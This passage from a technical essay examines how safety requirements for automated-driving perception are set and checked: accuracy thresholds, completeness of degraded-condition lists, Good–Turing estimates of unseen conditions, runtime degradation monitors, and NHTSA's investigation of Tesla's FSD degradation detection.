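If errors did not persist at all, a detector wrong in 86% of frames would meet the limit, so the required accuracy depends heavily on a growth rate that the study assumes.

Shahbeigi and colleagues finally require an accuracy of 0.889. A model with that accuracy is wrong in 11.1% of frames, about four times the derived limit of 2.7%. They call 0.889 a practical lower bound, after balancing the derived figure against validation results and other safety measures in the system's design, but they don't show how these make up the difference.

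The requirements also include a recall above 0.910 (the share of real lane markings that the model finds) and a precision above 0.995 (the share of its detections that are real), both calculated from the 2.7% limit. Any model that meets both has an accuracy of at least 0.906, so the 0.889 accuracy threshold has no effect on which models pass. An accuracy of 0.906 still allows more than three times the derived error rate.

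The position requirement limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is above the original limit.

All these thresholds apply to one domain, POD0, in which the weather is sunny. The study represents each POD as a tree of attributes. POD1 has rain instead of sun, and merging the two trees puts both under "weather". The merged tree describes both conditions, but the study does not derive thresholds for rain.

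The 0.66-metre limit, which the study applies to the whole ODD, could stay the same in rain because the lane is just as wide. The 143-frame figure is less certain because the study assumes a constant speed and a maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and a wet road may require a lower speed or gentler steering.

The accuracy threshold is the least likely to hold. Drops on the windscreen and reflections from the road can last for many frames, so errors probably persist more in rain than in sunshine. The detector would then have to be more accurate in rain, even though its task is harder. If the growth rate rose from 5% to 10%, the required accuracy would rise from 0.973 to 0.999 in the uncapped calculation, and from 0.757 to 0.860 in the capped one.

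Merging domains can also hide a failure if testers calculate one accuracy for the whole tree. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.92 on sunny frames, which make up 90% of the test set, and 0.62 on rainy frames, which make up the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.89, so it passes the 0.889 threshold despite being wrong in 38% of the rainy frames. Testers need to check each branch separately.

### A separate gap

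The frameworks lack guidance on which degraded conditions to list and on how severe those conditions can get before the requirement stops applying. These are separate gaps, since a team can list every condition and still write "fog" without a visibility limit, or specify that limit to the metre and forget snow. Teams need a systematic search to find the conditions, and measurements, weather records and tests on the model to set the limits.

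Missing ranges are probably easier to fix than missing conditions, because an assessor can see that "heavy rain" has no number but cannot see a condition that nobody wrote down. Some methods for setting ranges also exist. The Japanese carmakers use legal limits and statistics, and Hu and colleagues use experiments with human participants. Pass marks are harder to set, because the right one depends on what the rest of the car does when the detector performs badly.

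In the York claim, "the full range of degraded conditions" could mean every kind of condition or every degree of each one. The York grid helps more with kinds than with degrees, because a developer who completed all five grids would still have to decide how large a scratch counts as "high".

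## Whether a list can be complete, and what protects against omissions

A developer can search carefully, put a number on every limit and test every row of the grid, and the list may still lack road salt. A sceptic could build a general argument on this:

- A safe system has to work in every condition it meets.
- A public road is an open environment, so nobody can write a final list of its conditions.
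- A robustness argument covers only the conditions on its list.
- Therefore nobody can complete a robustness argument for a car on public roads.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but two of the premises are open to doubt. Safety engineers don't normally require a system to work in every condition, and a list might be final if it described changes to the image rather than their causes.

### Every condition, or enough of them

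For the residual-risk criterion in ISO 21448, the missing conditions matter only through a product:

risk from unlisted conditions = how often cars meet one × how often the meeting ends in a crash

A complete list would reduce the first factor to zero, but a team can also meet the criterion by keeping the product of the two factors small. For example, a car that slows down whenever its camera image looks strange reduces the second factor, even if nobody knows why the image is strange.

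The team has to judge rarity for the whole fleet. If each car meets a particular condition once in a hundred years, a fleet of 3.2 million cars will meet it about 88 times a day.

Keeping total risk within the criterion doesn't excuse every omission either. Suppose a developer forgot fog, but crashes in fog were too rare to push the total over the limit. An assessor could still object that anybody could have foreseen it. The sceptic therefore asks too much in demanding that developers cover every condition, but they do have to cover the foreseeable ones and show that the others add little risk.

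### Listing effects to close the list

There is no obvious limit to what can degrade an image, but the image itself is a finite grid of numbers. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, by Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) at York and Oxford, therefore models the effects on the image and ignores their causes. For example, rain, fog and airborne particles may all be present at once, and the paper models the colour shifts, blur and noise they produce together.

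For haze, Vardal and colleagues mix the colour of each pixel, x, with a haze colour, C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 the haze colour fills it. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness 50 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, white haze with ε = 0.4 changes them to 132 and 222, which reduces the difference from 150 to 90. The formula has an advantage over a list of causes because it can represent any even haze, including fog, spray, steam from a drain and kinds that nobody has thought of.

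The team needs other transformations for a patch of mud, a dead pixel or a ghost image, however, and then has to ask whether its list is complete. It could make the categories broad enough to cover any change to a single image, as the York table's two effects, pixel intensity and pixel position, do. But nobody can test every change in pixel intensity, because even the road-sign images that Vardal and colleagues use, which are 32 pixels square in three colours, can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different forms. Making the list specific enough to test leaves it open to omissions again. The two broad effects also leave out problems that no single image shows, such as late frames.

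### Complete relative to a taxonomy

If a team covers every branch of ISO 34503, its list is complete relative to that taxonomy, but the taxonomy may lack branches for some conditions.

Ryan and McDermid object more radically, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, that people describe an operating domain in terms that matter to people, such as road layouts, signs and weather, while a neural network receives arrays of numbers and may divide the world quite differently. In their example, a widely used detector labelled a picture of street art on a building as a bus. They argue that tightening the human description, or testing more edge cases within it, will at best close a few gaps and may create false confidence. They also warn that conditions that are hard for people, such as fog or rain, may not be equally hard for the model.

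One proposal is to work backwards from the trained model. Engineers would use the human description to design the model, then examine the trained model to find where it actually works, and analyse the gaps between the two for safety. They would retrain only if a gap posed a severe enough risk and the rest of the system couldn't deal with it more effectively.

Ryan and McDermid offer no experiment and say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. One challenge is translating the model's internal categories back into terms a safety engineer can use. The street art isn't a degraded condition, since the camera recorded it clearly. Their objection still applies to degraded images, because a team that divides fog into three levels assumes the detector's behaviour changes at roughly those levels. If a retrained model has different weak points, the team may have to redraw the levels even though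 the weather is the same.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians can estimate how often new things will turn up without knowing what they are. The best-known method is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

Suppose a fleet records 1,000 separate occasions on which a camera's image became bad, and engineers sort them by cause. Twelve causes appear exactly once. With N₁ for the number of types seen once and N for the number of events, the estimated chance that the next event has a new cause is

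N₁ / N = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%.

If we hide one of the 1,000 records at random, there is a 1.2% chance that it is one of the twelve, the only records whose causes don't appear in the other 999. The next event is in almost the same position as the hidden record, so the chance that its cause is not yet on record is also about 1.2%.

The number of causes seen twice shows how precise the estimate is. If there are five of them, the standard error is about

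√(12 + 2 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.47 percentage points,

which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.3% to 2.1%. The same two counts give a rough minimum for the number of causes still missing, using a formula that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984:

12² / (2 × 5) ≈ 14

The team would then know that its list probably lacks at least 14 causes, and that the missing causes together account for about one event in 80.

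This estimate can supply the first factor in the risk from unlisted conditions. If a bad image occurs once every 1,000 kilometres, a car encounters a new cause of bad images about once every 83,000 kilometres. If one in a hundred of those encounters ends in a crash, there is one crash per 8.3 million kilometres. A developer with a target of one per 100 million kilometres would miss it by a factor of 12, and would need either a longer list or a car that handles unlisted conditions better.

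How much a longer list helps depends on how many causes share the 1.2%. If 12 equally common causes share it, another 1,000 events should reveal seven or eight of them and reduce the chance of a new cause to about 0.4%. If 1,200 equally common causes share it, another 1,000 events should reveal about 12 and leave the chance at almost 1.2%. Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, has warned of such a "heavy tail" in automated driving. With a heavy tail, finding and fixing conditions one by one will hardly make the car safer, so the developer has to work on the second factor.

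The estimate rests on several assumptions, and driving data can break all of them.

The estimate assumes that the team counts independent events. If the team counts frames instead, a film of salt that appears on one drive may fill 170 of them. No cause then appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, even though the team has learned nothing more about the road.

The environment must be stable, meaning that the next event comes from the same mixture of roads, seasons and cars as the recorded ones. A fleet no longer meets this assumption if it moves to a colder country or its lenses have aged five years.

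The estimate depends on engineers sorting events consistently. If they file salt, pollen and soot under "dirt", the 12 single causes might become four, and the estimate would fall from 1.2% to 0.4%. A developer under pressure could improve the figure by using broader labels, so an assessor needs to see how the team sorted the events.

The records are complete only if every bad image is noticed and recorded. If the car's software overlooks a certain kind of glare, that glare is never counted.

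The method works better where testers control the sampling. In software testing, Marcel Böhme has used it to estimate the chance that the next randomly generated input will make a program do something new. The testing tool draws each input itself, so the testers know how it was chosen. Testers have less control over data from ordinary driving, because drivers choose their own routes and many stay at home in heavy snow.

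*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer et al., 2019) analyzes recorded drives using the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many draws it takes to collect every type at least once. The same calculation gives the 130 runs needed to reach all 32 situations in the mine. In its basic form, it requires the number of types and their frequencies, which a team doesn't know when it doubts its list. Good–Turing requires neither, but it estimates only how often to expect a new condition, which may be harmless or may belong to the unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448.

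### Whether robustness carries over

An incomplete list would matter less if a detector that works under the listed conditions also worked under unlisted ones. The list would then serve as a sample of possible conditions. Researchers have mainly used artificially degraded images to study whether robustness carries over in this way.

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one type of distortion could outperform people on that type but still do very badly on others. A network that had learned to handle salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was not robust to uniform noise, although the two look similar to people.

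ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019, gave the field a common test with 15 main types of image damage, including fog, frost and motion blur. Developers were not supposed to train on those types. Over the next two years, they found ways of altering training images that raised the scores considerably, which suggested that robustness carried over to types of damage not used in training.

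Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) cast doubt on that reading. They found that training methods tended to do better when their alterations were more similar to the test damage, as measured in a network's representation of both. They then built a second test from types of damage chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and several of the successful methods did significantly worse on it. Developers had trained on alterations that resembled the listed types, though not on the types themselves.

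*LAION-C* (2025), by Li, Klein and colleagues, points out that the huge collections of web images now used to train models already contain plenty of blurred and badly compressed images, so ImageNet-C no longer tests these models on anything unfamiliar. The team designed six stranger distortions, which proved difficult for current models. But the best models still matched or outperformed the best human observers on them, whereas people had usually done better in earlier comparisons.

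A large pretrained model is likely to handle more unlisted conditions than a small one, but this is hard to use in a safety case because the developer may not know which conditions were in the training data, and so which tests are new to the model. All these results come from classifiers sorting photographs, often with damage that would not occur on a road. They don't show how often a pedestrian detector that copes with mud will also cope with dead insects. They do suggest an easy check, which is to leave a few listed conditions out of training and then test the detector on them.

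### Monitors trained on degraded data

The remaining reply to the sceptic is that the car's software can detect when its input is too poor. A developer then wouldn't need to predict the condition, as long as the software recognised its effects in time.

Vardal and colleagues build such a monitor in seven steps:

1. Identify the factors likely to affect the model, and write transformations that imitate them.
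2. Apply the transformations to clean images, at several strengths and in every combination.
3. Run the model on each degraded dataset and record its accuracy.
4. Label each dataset according to whether that accuracy is good enough for normal driving.
5. Divide the labelled images into training and test data.
6. Train a second model, the monitor, to predict the label from an image.
7. Test the monitor.

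The monitor doesn't need the correct answer for an image, which matters because nobody is there on the road to check the car's reading of a sign.

Their trial used a classifier for German speed-limit signs that was right on 98% of clean images. They applied every combination of five haze strengths and five blur strengths to 4,110 images, which gave 25 datasets and 102,750 images. For illustration, they assumed that the car could drive normally if the classifier's accuracy was at least 70%, had to limit its speed between 40% and 70%, and had to stop or hand over below 40%. Normal driving was allowed for 15 of the datasets, seven required limited speed, and three required stopping or handing over. The trained monitor assigned 92% of the test images to the correct one of these three groups.

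This is a promising result for a first experiment, but 92% overstates how well the monitor works. A monitor that always output "drive normally" would have scored 60%. The researchers also shuffled the degraded images before splitting them into training and test sets, so almost every test image must have had near-duplicates in the training data, showing the same sign with slightly more or less haze. They tested the monitor only on haze and blur, the effects it had been trained on, so the trial gives no evidence about how it would respond to a cracked lens.

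That gap leads back to the sceptic's argument, because step 1 requires a list of factors and the monitor is a learned model with its own robustness problem. If training a classifier on one kind of damage often fails to prepare it for another, the same is probably true of a monitor. The monitor's task is easier, though, because it can be useful without recognising the sign. It may also err on the side of caution, within limits.

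Suppose that one image in a hundred is too degraded for safe driving, and that the monitor is right 92% of the time on both good and bad images. It then raises correct alarms on 0.92% of all images and false alarms on 7.92%, so only about one alarm in ten is correct. Vardal and colleagues recognise that people may ignore such a monitor or turn it off, and suggest waiting for several high-risk images before giving a warning. At 30 images a second, waiting for ten takes a third of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about nine metres. That delay is acceptable, but waiting won't remove false alarms that persist from frame to frame.

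An alternative is to flag any image that differs from the training data, which requires no list of factors. But Vardal and colleagues point out that unfamiliar images aren't always dangerous, and earlier research found that a good detector of unfamiliar inputs isn't necessarily a good safety monitor. For example, it may flag an image of an oddly painted van while the pedestrian detector is working perfectly.

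### Monitors fed with named conditions

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) study a car that parks itself while the driver walks away. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and use a fault tree to trace the events that could lead to it and the operating conditions behind each event. They put these conditions into a Bayesian network, together with the uncertainty in the model and its data. As the car drives, it feeds the conditions it observes into the network, which calculates how likely the detector is to be right and how uncertain that estimate is.

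The conditions have numerical boundaries, unlike "low" and "high" in the York table. Fog, for example, has five levels. The fourth covers visibility from 60 to 244 metres, and the fifth covers anything below 60. The method can also adjust such boundaries by learning rules from simulated drives. The example rules, as printed, need an engineer's review because two of them conflict. For a car at 60 km/h in light rain, with suitable lighting and sun angle, one rule places the situation inside the ODD and the other outside.

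This design lets an engineer easily see why the monitor's confidence fell, for example because of fog. But the monitor lacks any condition its designers omitted. The attributes that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive for detecting an obstacle include weather, light, sun angle, speed and the shape of the road, but not the state of the lens, so the network cannot account for mud on the camera. The team could use both approaches, with named conditions for what it foresees and an image-based monitor for everything else.

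A second kind of sensor gives protection that depends less on a complete list. If fog blinds the camera, radar may still detect the car ahead, even in conditions nobody foresaw. The benefit depends on the two sensors failing independently. Suppose each misses one obstacle in a hundred. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in 10,000. If heavy snow blinds both for one obstacle in a thousand, and their other misses are independent, both miss about one in 925. Snow then causes almost all the joint failures, so it is the condition the team most needs to list.

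### The investigation of Tesla's monitor

The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is an example of regulators questioning a monitor that is already in use. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles, over an alleged failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, expanded it to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and narrowed the alleged problem to the failure of a "degradation detection system" to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

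Investigators are looking at six incidents that may be related to the nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can't be turned into a crash rate without knowing how far the cars drove with FSD switched on and how much of that was in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. The count may also be too low because, according to NHTSA, Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes. A Good–Turing estimate based on such records would have the same weakness.

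Tesla introduced the monitor in 2021, when it began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to the regulator on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day, seven months after the crash. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Many safety arguments rely on learning from the field, which these dates suggest can be slow. By Tesla's analysis, even a prompt release might have made no difference to six of the nine crashes.

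The conditions at issue are glare, fog and airborne dust, which NHTSA calls relatively common. If the allegation is right, a longer list of conditions would not by itself have prevented these crashes, because FSD's weakness was in recognising conditions that any developer could name. In each of the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

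NHTSA's July 2026 letter defines reduced visibility conditions as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear", such as airborne obscurants or light sources, and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Like rain and darkness, a bright light may fall outside the definition if the camera can adjust its exposure. Because the definition depends on the effect on the system, it needs no list and covers conditions nobody has named. That suits an investigator looking back at crashes, but it would suit a developer less well because a tester couldn't classify a condition without first running the system, as with the York paper's "high" scratch.

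Tesla therefore has to tell NHTSA which conditions FSD cannot recognise, which it recognises and drives through, and which make it hand control back to the driver. For handovers, Tesla must also give the times between the obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the disengagement. These times are useful because a monitor can recognise fog correctly but too late for the driver to respond.

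In response to the request for conditions that FSD cannot recognise, Tesla can list only those that its engineers know the monitor misses, perhaps from tests or crashes. An empty list could mean either that the monitor is excellent or that nobody has looked for conditions it misses.

The request for performance figures is easier to answer properly. NHTSA asks at what distances the system can detect and classify objects, and how accurately it measures relative speed, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where severity varies, Tesla must state the visibility or fog density. If it has no such performance measurements, it must provide comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ and why.

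NHTSA also asks how Tesla developed the monitor, including how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data used to train, validate and test two versions of it, and how many correct and false alarms each version produced. An assessor would ask the York team the same questions about haze and blur. Other requests ask why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. Making a monitor less annoying can also make it less protective, and counts of missed detections would show whether that happened here.

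According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates camera degradation in glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results and for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

NHTSA has not found a safety defect. It says the available data "raise concerns", and the letter still uses the term "alleged defect". The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla refuses to recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

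Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on the crashes, the photon-counting system and the radar document. The August deadline still applied to the questions about unrecognised conditions and performance in fog, smoke and glare. Neither a public version of the answers nor a decision on the alleged defect appears to have come out by the end of October.

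The public may never see the most useful parts of Tesla's responses to NHTSA. Earlier in the case, Tesla asked the agency to keep one entire follow-up response confidential, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists. Carmakers have legitimate reasons to protect their software, but if Tesla has learned of conditions that its monitor cannot recognise and keeps them confidential, other developers of camera-based systems will have to discover them on the road themselves.
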